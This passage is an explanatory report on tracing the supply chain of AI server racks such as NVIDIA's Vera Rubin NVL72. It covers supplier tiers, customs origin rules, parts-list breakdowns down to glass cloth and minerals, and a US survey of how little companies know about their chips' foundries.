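# Tracing the Origin of AI Datacenter Hardware Through Its Supply Chain

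## AI servers, supplier tiers and what provenance means

An AI server is a computer for training and running machine-learning models. The largest now ship as whole racks, in which trays of processors share cooling, power and networking equipment. Tracing a server's origin means finding out which companies made it and its parts, where and from what materials they made them, and who handled the parts before the server reached a datacenter. It does not include tracking where the finished machine goes afterwards or whether anyone smuggles it.

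Tracing hardware gets harder as supply networks grow. *Supply Chain Traceability Principles* by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in September 2026, links that growth to greater exposure to disruption, fraud and counterfeit materials.

### From the mine to the rack

The chain starts with a miner, who extracts ore, and a refiner, who turns the ore into metal or another material pure enough for industry. For several metals, the refiner is called a smelter. A material maker then turns the refined material into a usable form, such as copper foil, solder or thin silicon discs called wafers. Wafer making and chip making are separate trades, sometimes in separate countries. In U.S. Customs and Border Protection's ruling letter *The country of origin of silicon metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistors (“Si MOSFET”)*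 (2025), crystal growth and raw wafer production take place in Taiwan, and the transistors are made on those wafers in the United States.

A wafer foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Country of Origin of an Analog Integrated Circuit* (2024) describes the steps for a chip from the company 3PEAK. Engineers in China draw the circuit and convert it into a file, which a foundry in Japan or Taiwan can use to make photomasks, the stencils for the pattern. The foundry deposits thin films on the wafer, shines ultraviolet light through a mask onto a light-sensitive coating, etches away unwanted material, fires ions into selected areas to change their electrical behaviour, and lays down aluminium or copper wiring. A wafer from Japan carries 12,000 chips and one from Taiwan carries 36,000, all still bare dies. A packager in China then thins the wafer,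 saws it into separate dies, attaches each die to a metal frame, secures the connections with gold wire, seals the assembly in epoxy and tests it.

The supply chain is a tree that branches wherever someone adds a material. The gold, the epoxy and the metal frame have their own suppliers, and a trace that follows only the silicon will miss those suppliers.

Component makers supply the other small parts, such as capacitors, connectors and bare circuit boards. Subsystem makers combine chips and components into populated boards, power supplies and cooling units. An original design manufacturer (ODM) designs and builds the server, either for another company to sell or directly for a cloud company. An original equipment manufacturer (OEM) sells the server under its own brand to the datacenter operator. The cloud operator is at the end of the chain and runs the rack. The largest cloud operators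 are called hyperscalers.

Companies can move between these roles. According to AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), the chip designer AMD bought the server builder ZT Systems in March 2025 for $3.2 billion in cash plus shares. AMD kept the design business and in October sold the manufacturing business to Sanmina, which it also made its preferred manufacturing partner for complex AI systems. A parts record from before the purchase that lists ZT Systems as the maker therefore refers to a manufacturing business that has since had two other owners, AMD and Sanmina.

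### Tier numbers depend on who is counting

A supplier's tier is its distance from the buyer. NIST (2024), in a draft guide to checking suppliers, counts tiers from the end user. First-tier suppliers sell directly to the end user, second-tier suppliers sell to the first tier, and so on for as many tiers as the organisation chooses to include. Suppliers below the first tier are called sub-tier suppliers, and the buyer normally has no contract with them.

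A datacenter operator who buys from an OEM therefore has the OEM as its tier one. The OEM, counting from its own desk, has the ODM or a board maker as tier one. Here is how the numbers shift for a simple chain in which the ODM buys the processors:

| Company | Operator buys from an OEM | Operator buys directly from the ODM | The OEM does the counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEM | 1 | not involved | the buyer |
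| ODM | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip designer | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Foundry | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Raw wafer maker | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Real supply chains are less orderly. AMD lists hyperscale customers, OEMs and ODMs among the companies that deployed its AI processors in 2025. Its agreement with OpenAI ties OpenAI's right to buy AMD shares partly to purchases of processors by OpenAI, by its affiliates "or indirectly through third parties". AMD could therefore be a tier-one supplier to OpenAI for one batch of processors and a tier-two or tier-three supplier for the next.

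Supplier tiers also depend on contracts rather than the movement of goods. In the 3PEAK case, wafers go from the foundry to the packager, but 3PEAK contracts with both, so both are its tier-one suppliers and neither has to be a supplier to the other. Someone who asks the packager about a wafer's history may therefore be asking a company that never bought the wafer.

"We trace to tier three" therefore means little unless the speaker says whose tier three it is. The useful measure is provenance depth, the number of tiers below the finished product that a buyer's record reaches. In the chain above, for an operator who buys through an OEM, a depth of three reaches the chip designer but not the foundry.

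### Provenance, pedigree, traceability and the bill of materials

NIST's glossary defines *provenance* as the chronology of an item's "origin, development, ownership, location, and changes". This means a record of who made the item and its parts, where they were made, who has owned or held them, and what anyone changed. A processor that spent four months in an unknown broker's warehouse therefore has a gap in its provenance, even if nobody doubts which foundry made it.

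Pedigree is provenance that has been validated with evidence. NIST's definition of *pedigree* also covers composition, which for microelectronics includes the component's materials. A supplier's spreadsheet that lists "Taiwan" beside a part number is a provenance claim. It becomes pedigree once the buyer has confirmed it, for example by checking the foundry's production records and examining the part.

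Traceability is the ability to reconstruct an item's lineage, use or location. In *Supply Chain Traceability*, an earlier draft of the NIST work, Pease, Wallace and colleagues (2025) describe how companies might build it. Each company writes a record when it makes, assembles, ships, receives or puts into use a uniquely numbered item. Each record links to an earlier one and includes that record's cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the earlier record. A buyer can then trace the installed product back to the original part. The hash reveals later edits but not entries that were false from the start, so Pease and colleagues note that the scheme depends partly on the honesty of individual contributors.

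A bill of materials is the list of parts in a product. An indentured bill of materials also shows which parts go into which larger part. A hardware bill of materials, or HBOM, is a machine-readable list for hardware that includes maker and origin data where known. A parts list serves a different purpose from a provenance record, so it can be complete even if every origin is blank, while a good origin record for one chip does not cover the server's other parts.

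### Four meanings of "where is it from?"

The question of where a piece of hardware comes from combines four questions: where it was last assembled, where each part was made, who owns the manufacturer, and who handled it on the way. These often have different answers.

Suppose a company designs a processor in the United States, a foundry in Taiwan fabricates it, a plant in Malaysia packages it and a factory in Vietnam solders it to a board. This route is a composite, but its manufacturing stages are ordinary. AMD told U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) that foundries in the United States or Taiwan fabricate the dies for its Ryzen and EPYC processors (EPYC is the server line), and that packaging happens in China, Malaysia or Taiwan, depending on capacity. That makes as many as six routes, and you cannot tell from the model name which one a processor took. In a separate letter on desktop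 computers, CBP describes a processor of Taiwanese origin going onto a motherboard in Vietnam before final assembly in China.

Customs law assigns a product a single country of origin, because duties and import markings depend on it. Under the American test of "substantial transformation", that is the last country in which processing gave the article a new name, character or use. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of System-on-Chip integrated circuits* (2025) applies this test to AMD's processors and assigns origin to the country of fabrication, because the dies leave the foundry with all the circuitry they need and packaging does not substantially transform them. The processor in the example is therefore Taiwanese, even though it was packaged in Malaysia, and the country where it was designed does not matter either. Packaging it in China would not have changed its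 origin or made it subject to the extra American duties on Chinese goods. A processor from an American foundry need not carry a country mark, since the marking rule covers only foreign articles.

The country of origin can change again when the processor is mounted on a circuit board. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2024) ruled that a video adapter originated in Taiwan, where its circuit board assembly was made. According to *CBP rules on origin of video adapters*, the agency found that various components were substantially transformed when they became part of the board, and that the later assembly in China was too simple to change the origin. If the agency applied the same reasoning to the processor's board, the board's origin would be Vietnam, and the label would no longer name the foundry's country. This outcome is likely but not certain, because the agency decides case by case.

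A "country of origin" label therefore covers only one of the four questions, and which one varies. For a bare chip, the label usually gives the place of fabrication. *US chipmakers outsourcing manufacturing will escape China's tariffs* (Baptista and Pan, 2025) reports that China's semiconductor association also treats the place of fabrication as the origin, for both packaged and unpackaged chips. For other goods, the label may give the place of assembly, and NIST warns buyers that this country can differ from the countries where the subcomponents were made. The rule has also changed with the technology. In 1980 the American agency held that packaging was the step that transformed a chip, because the bare die had no use until it was packaged.

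A buyer may learn little about where the parts of a complete AI rack were made from the rack's legal country of origin. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) covers the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 18 compute trays. Workers in Mexico assemble the rack from Chinese, Taiwanese and Vietnamese components. For trade remedies, meaning the extra duties aimed at particular countries, the rack's origin is Taiwan, because the Taiwanese compute trays do the essential processing. Under the North American trade agreement, the same rack counts as an originating good, because the agreement's rules deem "digital processing units" to qualify. Both findings are legally correct, but neither shows which components came from China or where the processors on the Taiwanese trays were fabricated. The agency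 rules on facts the importer supplies, which it assumes to be accurate but may verify later, so in NIST's terms the ruling is closer to a provenance claim than to pedigree.

None of this takes ownership into account. Engineers in China designed the 3PEAK chip and a Chinese plant packages it, but its legal origin is Japan or Taiwan. The reverse can also happen when a company from one country owns a factory in another. The final version of NIST's supplier guide, *NIST Cybersecurity Supply Chain Management* (Boyens, McWhite and Calloway, 2026), treats provenance as a separate component of an assessment from foreign ownership, control or influence. According to the 2024 draft, some countries also require companies they neither own nor control to share information with their security services, an obligation that an investigation of owners alone would miss.

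Handling has little effect on a country-of-origin label. In one ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered a microcontroller fabricated in Singapore, packaged in China, and loaded in Korea with firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. The agency based its origin analysis on the work in Singapore and did not count loading the firmware as a transformation. That is reasonable for setting a duty but backwards for a security team, since whoever loads the firmware can influence what the chip will do.

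### Why buyers trace, and how far down

Most of the security guidance addresses the risk of tampering. An attacker might alter a chip, swap a component or load malicious firmware at a factory, repair shop or warehouse. NIST suggests limiting hardware research to "logic-bearing" components, and to whether they store, send or otherwise process data. Tracing for this purpose has to identify who makes and handles those components, including whoever loads their firmware, but seldom has to go back to the mines that supplied the raw materials.

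The risk of losing supply depends on how concentrated production is. A buyer with three OEMs still depends on one factory if all three buy the same part from it. To assess this risk, the trace must reach the choke point, a stage that few firms perform, which may be as far upstream as a refinery.

Some laws forbid buyers from using products made by named companies, or products that contain their parts. Ownership and corporate identity matter more than geography for these bans, because a banned company may have plants in many countries and sell under other names. The wording of the ban determines how far down the supply chain tracing must go, which can be to any tier where a listed company's part might enter. NIST points out that such a part is more likely to be found in lower tiers because they have more suppliers.

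Forced labour and conflict finance, the funding of armed groups through the mineral trade, do not affect how a server works, so inspecting the rack cannot reveal them. Tin from a mine that pays a militia, for example, solders as well as any other tin. Tracing therefore has to reach the workplace where the abuse may occur, which for minerals means the smelter and, beyond it, the mine.

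## Breaking an AI rack down into subsystems, components and materials

Before tracing an AI rack, the buyer lists its subsystems, splits each into components, splits those into chips and materials, and records who makes each item and where. The result is an indentured bill of materials with origin data.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a good rack to practise on. It is the newest liquid-cooled NVL72 rack from the American chip designer NVIDIA. Cloud companies were already running it in July 2026, and NVIDIA has published how many of each main part it contains.

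### Reading the maker's counts

NVIDIA lists 72 Rubin GPUs in the rack, the processors that do most of the AI arithmetic, and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside them. The GPUs and CPUs sit in 18 compute trays. Nine more trays hold the switch chips through which the GPUs exchange data. The company counts 1.3 million components and nearly 1,300 chips in the rack. It weighs about as much as a pickup truck.

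Tracing a rack is easier than its component count suggests, because a tracer works by part number and ten thousand identical capacitors take up one line. The rack also contains many copies of the same board. Each compute tray holds two of these boards, which NVIDIA calls superchips, and each board has two GPUs, one CPU and 17,000 components. The 36 boards carry 612,000 components, or 47% of the rack's total. Domino Theory, reporting on a keynote by NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, gives more than 18,000 components per board, which would bring the share to about half. A full parts list for one board therefore covers roughly half of the rack by count. The boards may still differ in origin, because manufacturers often approve several suppliers for the same capacitor.

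The count of "nearly 1,300 chips" per rack leaves out many parts. A specification table at Wccftech lists 1,296 "NVIDIA + HBM4 chips" per rack, with 30 per superchip and 12 per GPU. HBM4 is high-bandwidth memory, built as stacks of memory dies, and the table counts each stack as one chip. The 36 superchips account for 1,080 of the total. The other 216 match the rack's 144 network chips, 36 switch chips, and 18 BlueField-4 data processors with two dies each. The total therefore excludes power chips, ordinary memory and the management controller, so tracing only the counted chips would miss some of the most security-sensitive parts in the rack.

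Supplier counts are harder to use. In July 2026, NVIDIA put the Vera Rubin supply chain at 300 partners and more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. In May, it had said that 150 of its partners were in Taiwan. Bitiukov (2026), in *AI-Driven Supply Chain*, reports that Microsoft's cloud business has more than 200 component suppliers and more than 29 factories and hubs. Microsoft's factory count is far lower even though it plans for millions of servers, probably because each company counts the businesses it deals with rather than the whole supply chain. None of these totals comes with a full list of names, so they indicate scale but can't be used to fill in a parts list.

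### Filling in the parts list

The breakdown should begin with the rack's exact configuration and its date, because two racks with the same product name can contain different parts. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that NVIDIA lets customers replace the compute tray's BlueField-4, power delivery and management modules with their own designs. They expect most of the largest cloud companies to replace BlueField-4. Materials can also change. In February 2026, NVIDIA was still deciding whether two of the tray's circuit boards needed quartz cloth or could go back to cheaper glass.

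The next step is to split each subsystem into pieces that somebody buys as a unit. A compute tray breaks down into ten modules:

- two Strata modules, which are the superchip boards;
- four Orchid modules, which hold network chips, storage and sockets for network cables;
- a midplane, a circuit board that connects the front of the tray to the back;
- a power delivery module;
- a BlueField-4 module;
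- a system management module.

Each of these splits again into a bare circuit board, chips, connectors, small electrical parts and a cold plate, which is a metal block that coolant flows through. The chips split into dies and packaging, and the other parts split into materials.

Each line then gets a maker, a factory site and one of four confidence grades. "Confirmed" means that NVIDIA or the supplier has named the company for that part. "Reported" means that an analyst or journalist has. "Inferred" means that the name is based on market share or on what the company usually makes. "Open" means that the entry still needs research, not that someone is known to be withholding the information.

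The factory site is usually the harder cell to fill. NVIDIA's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), an interview with its operations chief Deb Shoquist, names Foxconn and Wistron as partners, but both have plants in several countries. The customs ruling on the earlier GB300 rack placed final assembly in Mexico, but a tracer cannot assume the same for a Vera Rubin rack. Shoquist is more specific about the cable cartridges that connect the trays, saying Amphenol makes them in Vietnam on more than a hundred automated lines.

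A first pass over the main subsystems looks like this:

| Subsystem | Component | Maker | Factory site | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | Superchip board assembly | Wistron, Foxconn | Open | Reported |
| Compute trays | Automated tray assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Open | Reported |
| Compute trays | Board-to-board connectors | Amphenol | Open | Reported |
| Switch trays | Switch chips | NVIDIA (design) | Open | Confirmed |
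| Power | Power shelves and supplies | Open | Open | Open |
| Cooling | Cold plates | AVC, Delta, Boyd, CoolIT, Auras | Open | Inferred |
| Cooling | Quick disconnects for coolant hoses | Colder Products Company, Danfoss, Stäubli, Parker Hannifin | Open | Inferred |
| Cabling | Copper cable cartridges | Amphenol | Vietnam | Confirmed |
| Optics | Optical components | Coherent, Lumentum | Open | Confirmed as suppliers, exact part inferred |
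| Structure | Rack rails | Nan Juen | Open | Reported |

How much the public knows about a part has little to do with how important it is. Rack rails are simple metalwork, yet Lee (2026), in *Nan Juen to ship Vera Rubin rails in August*, identifies a maker and a shipping date in a story about the company's sales outlook. Investors will read about rails if they affect a company's profits, and suppliers have a reason to advertise winning NVIDIA's business, but some have signed agreements that forbid it. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 6*, a Korean blogger's index of the platform's suppliers, warns that non-disclosure agreements cover most supplier relationships and market shares, and that its list may contain gaps and wrong guesses.

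The cooling system is another reason to trace more than the chips. According to Chu and colleagues, a liquid metal containing indium carries heat from the GPU package to the cold plate, and a layer of gold protects the cold plate's copper from corrosion. A buyer tracing the rack's gold would have to ask the cold plate maker as well as the chip packager.

### From the GPU package to glass yarn

A Rubin GPU package contains two large processor dies, two smaller dies that handle communication, and eight stacks of HBM4. Chu and colleagues describe the processor as a 3-nanometre design. NVIDIA names the Taiwanese foundry TSMC as a partner since 1998, so it is safe to infer that TSMC makes the dies, but not which plant makes them. NVIDIA names the Taiwanese companies SPIL and KYEC and the American company Amkor as its partners for assembly and testing.

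The memory comes from a different set of companies. Chu and colleagues treat the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung as the main HBM4 candidates for Rubin, and judged in February 2026 that the American maker Micron was effectively no longer a candidate. That was an analyst's forecast made during product testing, so it needs to be checked against the racks that shipped. Each rack has 576 stacks, and identifying which company made them requires the batch's production records, because the name "Rubin" on a package does not identify the memory maker.

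Dies and memory ultimately rest on the substrate, a small, very dense circuit board that connects the package to the main board. NVIDIA lists Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, among its partners. The substrate depends heavily on two Japanese materials.

Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF) is a resin film that insulates the layers of copper wiring in a chip package from each other. James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*, puts Ajinomoto's market share above 95%.

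The other is T-glass, a glass-fibre cloth that stiffens the substrate's core. It expands very little when heated, which helps keep a large substrate from warping under the chip. TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026) puts the Japanese company Nittobo's market share at about 90%, and *〈基板向けガラスクロス〉独走する日東紡*, by the Japanese business journalist 小島 (2026), puts its world share in glass cloth for package substrates above 90%.

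The main circuit boards use other grades of glass cloth, which makers choose because they absorb less of a high-speed signal. TrendForce puts Nittobo's share of one of these grades, NER-glass, at 60 to 70%. Listing every grade as "glass cloth" would therefore combine materials that differ in use and in how much they depend on one supplier.

Nittobo makes both the yarn and the cloth, and the two can come from different countries. Tom's Hardware reports that the company is doubling yarn capacity at a plant in Taiwan and bringing the yarn to Japan for weaving. Nittobo has also arranged for a competitor, Nan Ya Plastics of Taiwan, to do some of the weaving. An entry of "Nittobo, Japan" could therefore be wrong about where the glass was melted, where the cloth was woven and which company wove it.

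The companies named in this chain end with the makers of glass yarn. Glass is made from silica and other minerals, but the quarries that supply them for T-glass remain unidentified, as do the sources of the chemicals in Ajinomoto's film. Even so, the chain is long. Suppose an operator buys the rack from an OEM, which buys trays from an ODM, which buys boards from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA contracts directly with the substrate maker, that company is in the operator's fourth tier of suppliers. The firm that presses glass cloth and resin into sheets for the core is in the fifth, and Nittobo is in the sixth.

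Most of the last few steps infer the supplier from market share. An entry based on a 95% share is probably right, but it doesn't establish provenance, because the entry would be the same for a rack whose film came from another supplier. However, the more concentrated a tier is, the less a buyer needs a supplier's cooperation to work out which companies are in it.

### From the power module to gallium and tantalum

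The rack converts electricity for the processors in steps. Four power shelves, each with six power supplies, turn alternating current at 415 to 480 volts into direct current at 50 volts. A liquid-cooled copper bar carries the current to the trays. On each superchip board, a converter lowers the voltage from 50 to 12, and regulators beside the processors lower it to 1.

According to Chu and colleagues, the converter now sits on the board itself to reduce the power wasted as heat in the wiring, which rises with the square of the current. The board draws about 4,800 watts, which takes 96 amps at 50 volts but 400 amps at 12 volts. Delivering that power at 12 volts would therefore waste about 17 times as much in the same wiring, or (400 ÷ 96)². Only the modules at the front of the tray still get 12-volt power from the separate power delivery module. A tracer who looked for conversion parts only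 in that module would miss those on the superchip boards.

A converter consists mainly of transistors, capacitors and magnetic parts. The transistors switch the current on and off rapidly, and the capacitors smooth the output. The materials depend on the type of each part. A power transistor may be silicon or gallium nitride, and a capacitor may be ceramic, aluminium or tantalum. A silicon transistor traces back to a silicon wafer rather than to gallium, and a ceramic capacitor does not trace back to tantalum, so the tracer needs the part number before recording a mineral.

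If the transistors are gallium nitride, possible manufacturers include Infineon of Germany and Innoscience of China. Refiners recover gallium mainly as a by-product of processing bauxite for aluminium, and China produces nearly all of the world's new supply. If some of the capacitors are tantalum, possible manufacturers include KEMET and Kyocera AVX, American companies owned by Taiwanese and Japanese companies respectively. They make the capacitors from tantalum powder, and much of the world's tantalum ore comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda. These facts describe the industry as a whole and are not evidence that a particular company's transistor or a particular country's tantalum is in this rack.

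Some of the information missing from free sources can be bought. Chu and colleagues publish the voltage steps but keep the quantities and prices of the power chips for paying customers. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 Component BoM and Power Budget Model* is a commercial parts list for this rack that also covers circuit boards down to their laminate and glass-fibre content. Engineers can also do a teardown, taking a tray apart and reading the markings on its components. These markings can identify the transistor's maker but not the company that refined the gallium.

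### From the transceiver to indium phosphide

Inside the rack, the GPUs communicate over about 5,000 copper cables. Optical parts are used where the network leaves the rack, and their number depends on the customer. Chu and colleagues describe two arrangements of sockets for optical transceivers, the plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back again. These work out to 72 or 144 sockets per rack, and they think the larger number will be more common. But they expect Meta and xAI to use copper cables with built-in signal chips for the first link out of the rack, in which case the sockets would hold no lasers. A parts list therefore has to state whether it covers the rack as delivered or as connected to the network.

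A transceiver's light comes from a laser, and many of the lasers in fast datacenter links are made of indium phosphide, a crystal that emits light at wavelengths suited to optical fibre. Shoquist names Coherent and Lumentum, both American companies, as optical suppliers in which NVIDIA has invested. She said NVIDIA invested because its optical partners had the technology but lacked the scale and capital to build factories for the volumes it needed.

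The companies one tier down grow the crystal and slice it into wafers. Borecraft's *Nvidia's fiber optics and copper partnership* (2026) attributes 90% of production to Sumitomo, AXT and JX. It also reports that supply falls more than 70% short of demand, and that a 1.6-terabit transceiver needs about 2.7 times as much of the material as an 800-gigabit one, for twice the speed. Borecraft is a blog that took these figures from a news site's account of Chinese market analyses. The three names are plausible because all are established producers, but the shortage figure needs a better source before anyone uses it for planning.

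A wafer is harder to trace when three companies together supply 90% of the market than when one company does. A buyer can tell that the wafer in a given laser probably came from Sumitomo, JX or AXT, but not which one. This matters because Sumitomo and JX are Japanese, while AXT is an American company that makes its wafers in China. Only the laser maker's purchasing records can show whose wafer it used.

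Indium is mostly a by-product of zinc refining, and China is the largest producer. It is still unclear which refiners supply which wafer makers. Indium enters the rack both in the lasers and in the liquid metal on the GPUs, so it helps to sort the finished list by material as well as by subsystem.

### The management controller

A baseboard management controller is a small computer that costs very little compared with a GPU. It runs whenever a server has power, even if the main processors are off. Administrators use it to restart the machine, monitor its temperatures and update its firmware remotely. An attacker who took control of it could use the same functions.

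According to Chu and colleagues, each BlueField-4 module in NVIDIA's standard design carries an AST2600 controller from Aspeed, a Taiwanese chip designer. That comes to 18 controllers per rack. The rack also contains other management parts, such as a management module with its own CPU in each switch tray.

This information does not apply to most of the largest buyers. They tend to replace BlueField-4 and design their own management modules, so public sources may not identify the controller. This is mostly a problem for outsiders, because a cloud company that designed the module has its own parts list. A smaller buyer with the standard version can at least start tracing the controller from Aspeed.

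Below Aspeed, the entries to fill in are the foundry, the packager and whoever writes and loads the firmware. These are the companies that could tamper with the controller, which is plainly one of the logic-bearing parts that NIST suggests concentrating on. The branch continues to a silicon wafer, purified silicon and eventually quartz, but a security trace can stop before reaching those materials.

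The record for the four branches then reads as follows. "Candidate" means only that the company makes that type of part.

| Branch | Part or material | Companies | Country | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU package | Processor dies | TSMC | Taiwanese company, plant open | Inferred |
| GPU package | Stacked memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korean companies, plants open | Reported as a forecast |
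| GPU package | Substrate | Unimicron | Taiwanese company, plant open | Inferred |
| GPU package | Resin film | Ajinomoto | Japanese company, plant open | Inferred from a share above 95% |
| GPU package | T-glass cloth | Nittobo, some weaving by Nan Ya | Japan, possibly Taiwan | Inferred from a share of about 90% |
| GPU package | Glass yarn | Nittobo | Taiwan, other plants open | Inferred |
| GPU package | Minerals and resin chemicals | Open | Open | Open |
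| Power | Converters and regulators | Open | Open | Open |
| Power | Gallium nitride transistors, if present | Candidates: Infineon, Innoscience | Open | Open |
| Power | Gallium | Open | Mostly China | Inferred |
| Power | Tantalum capacitors, if present | Candidates: KEMET, Kyocera AVX | Open | Open |
| Power | Tantalum ore | Open | Largely DR Congo and Rwanda | Inferred |
| Optics | Lasers | Coherent, Lumentum | American companies, plants open | Inferred |
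| Optics | Indium phosphide wafers | Sumitomo, AXT or JX | Japan or China | Inferred from weak evidence |
| Optics | Indium | Open | China is the largest producer | Inferred |
| Management | Controller chip | Aspeed, in the standard design | Taiwanese company | Reported |
| Management | Foundry, packager, firmware loader | Open | Open | Open |
| Management | Wafer, silicon and quartz | Open | Open | Open |

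### Small purchases that can hold up the rack

Glass cloth would rank near the bottom of these lines by cost, but in August 2026 小島 reported that limited supplies of it were slowing the growth of the whole industry. According to TrendForce, as substrates get larger, manufacturers double the amount of T-glass in the core to keep them rigid and add more layers. Demand for cloth therefore rises faster than the number of chips. Rubin's substrate is larger and has more layers than its predecessor's.

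Expanding T-glass production costs little compared with AI spending. Li (2026), in *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*, reports that Nittobo will invest a further 20 billion yen, about $127 million, to raise T-glass capacity to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 level. Chu and colleagues put the Rubin build-out at $500 billion, about 4,000 times as much. The comparison is rough, since Nittobo's latest investment covers only part of the expansion and doesn't directly show the price of the cloth in one rack. But even if the full cost were ten times higher, it would be a fraction of one per cent of what customers are spending on the racks.

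Investment also takes years to add capacity, and Nittobo does not expect to reach the higher capacity until fiscal 2029. *What Does Nittobo Do?* (Sean, 2026) identifies new yarn furnaces as the bottleneck in expansion, so extra looms alone would not solve the problem. TrendForce expected no new Nittobo capacity before mid-2027. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that the scarcest grades include low-expansion cloth and one of the low-loss grades. DIGITIMES reported in April 2026 that the Japanese company Asahi Kasei had entered the market to challenge Nittobo.

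Buying a different brand of AI processor may not reduce an operator's dependence on a single glass supplier. TrendForce lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft alongside NVIDIA among the companies that Nittobo supplies with T-glass. An operator who splits orders between NVIDIA racks and a cloud company's own chips could still depend on the same glass furnaces, and a record that stopped at the chip designer would not show this.

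Material shortages also affect the more expensive parts made from those materials. Counterpoint Research expected substrate makers to raise prices by 3 to 5% per quarter in the first half of 2026, and forecast a 20% shortfall because new plants would not be ready until 2027. *The ABF substrate data center roadmap* (Uko, 2026) also describes substrates as a bottleneck for AI processors as demand rises and packages get larger.

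Resin film also carries a political risk. In August 2026 James reported that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China it would cut their supply of ABF by 30%, after Beijing restricted exports of rare earths. China makes less than 5% of the film it needs. The report is unconfirmed, but it shows how a decision by one supplier of an obscure material could affect chip packaging across a country. A buyer with a Chinese packager in its supply chain would want to know about such a decision.

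NVIDIA has sought to secure supply further down the chain for glass cloth than for optics. According to Borecraft, its $4 billion investment in Coherent and Lumentum funds lasers and other optical components but not the indium phosphide wafers they depend on. For glass cloth, an industry observer told Tom's Hardware that it was the first time he had seen NVIDIA approach material suppliers in that part of the chain directly to secure capacity. The concern is that other chip buyers will have to compete for whatever capacity NVIDIA has not reserved.

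## How much buyers know at each tier

Outsiders have to infer much of a rack's parts list. The companies that buy and build the hardware have contracts, invoices and the right to ask questions, but they also know little about the tiers below their own suppliers. Most measurements of how much buyers know come from other products, such as cars and fighter jets, and only some of the findings apply to AI servers.

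### Which foundry made the chips

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department began a survey of mature-node chips, the older types of chip that do routine work such as regulating power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, released that December, covers 97 companies that put chips into their products in aerospace and defence, cars, consumer goods, industrial equipment, healthcare and technology. The companies had nearly $3 trillion in combined annual revenue, and their products contained chips worth an estimated $111 billion, more than a sixth of global chip sales in 2023.

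The bureau asked whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned foundries in China:

- 44% of the companies could not tell;
- 38% said that some of their products did;
- 17% could rule it out.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the survey, *BIS Publishes Assessment on the Use of Mature-Node Chips* (2024), the official in charge called companies "shockingly unaware" of where their chips came from. The release rounds the 44% up to "about half".

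The question concerned only where a foundry processed the wafer and the nationality of the foundry's owner, so it left out packaging and the Chinese plants of TSMC, Samsung and Texas Instruments. Products that contained or probably contained a chip from a Chinese-owned foundry made up 66% of sales, and this share rose to 84% when chips from any foundry in China were counted. Companies could say with high confidence that products making up 10% of sales had no chips from Chinese-owned foundries, but this share fell to less than 1% when the question covered all foundries in China.

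Defence suppliers could identify the foundry for only 23% of defence products that contained or probably contained Chinese-made chips. That figure excludes products that suppliers believed had no such chips, so it does not cover defence products in general. American or European companies designed virtually all the Chinese-made chips in the survey, so a chip's brand is little help in identifying the foundry. Taking the product apart may not help either, because often nothing on the chip shows who fabricated it.

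All these figures are the companies' own estimates. The companies had full or fairly high confidence in their knowledge of the chips in just under a third of their products, but the estimates don't vary much with confidence. Companies with full confidence put the Chinese-made share at 1.6% of chip value, those with fairly high confidence at 0.7%, and less confident companies at 1.1% as a group. This is mildly reassuring, but companies that rely on the same incomplete supplier records could all make the same mistake.

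A bigger problem is that three large companies accounted for more than half of the mature-node chips in the survey and 80% of the estimated Chinese-made ones. The bureau also chose industries that use many such chips. The 44% is therefore good evidence that ignorance is common among large manufacturers, but it isn't an estimate for all American companies.

### Why a rare kind of chip turns up in most products

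The bureau estimated that Chinese-owned foundries made 2.8% of the chips in these products by number but 1.3% by value, because their chips tend to be cheap. Most of the products can still contain such chips, because a single one is enough for a product to be counted.

Suppose each chip has a 2.8% chance of coming from a Chinese-owned foundry. The chance that it comes from somewhere else is 0.972, and the chance that all *n* chips in a product do is 0.972 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one Chinese-made chip is therefore:

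1 − (1 − 0.028)^*n*

A product with 25 chips would have about a 51% chance of containing at least one from a Chinese-owned foundry, and a product with 100 chips would have about a 94% chance. The average car in the survey had more than 1,700 chips, so at the same rate it would contain about 48 from Chinese-owned foundries.

The formula assumes that each chip's origin is independent of the others. This is not true of real products, because manufacturers buy the same part in bulk. A product with 100 chips might contain four copies each of 25 different parts. If all four copies of a part always came from the same foundry, the product would have only 25 independent chances, and the probability would be 51% rather than 94%.

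The share of chips that are Chinese-made also varies by company. If the three largest users had just over half of all the chips and 80% of the Chinese-made ones, a little over 1% of everyone else's chips would be Chinese-made. At that rate, a product with 100 independent chips would have about a 68% chance of containing a Chinese-made one.

The formula reaches the survey's 66% at about 38 independent chips, but products with mature-node chips often contain hundreds or thousands. This suggests that Chinese-made chips cluster in certain parts and companies, although the comparison is rough because the bureau weighted its 66% by sales.

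For a buyer, "none" is a much stronger claim than "very few", because the manufacturer must know the foundry for every chip in the product to support it. A sample of the manufacturer's parts can be enough to support "very few".

### An American aircraft with Chinese magnets

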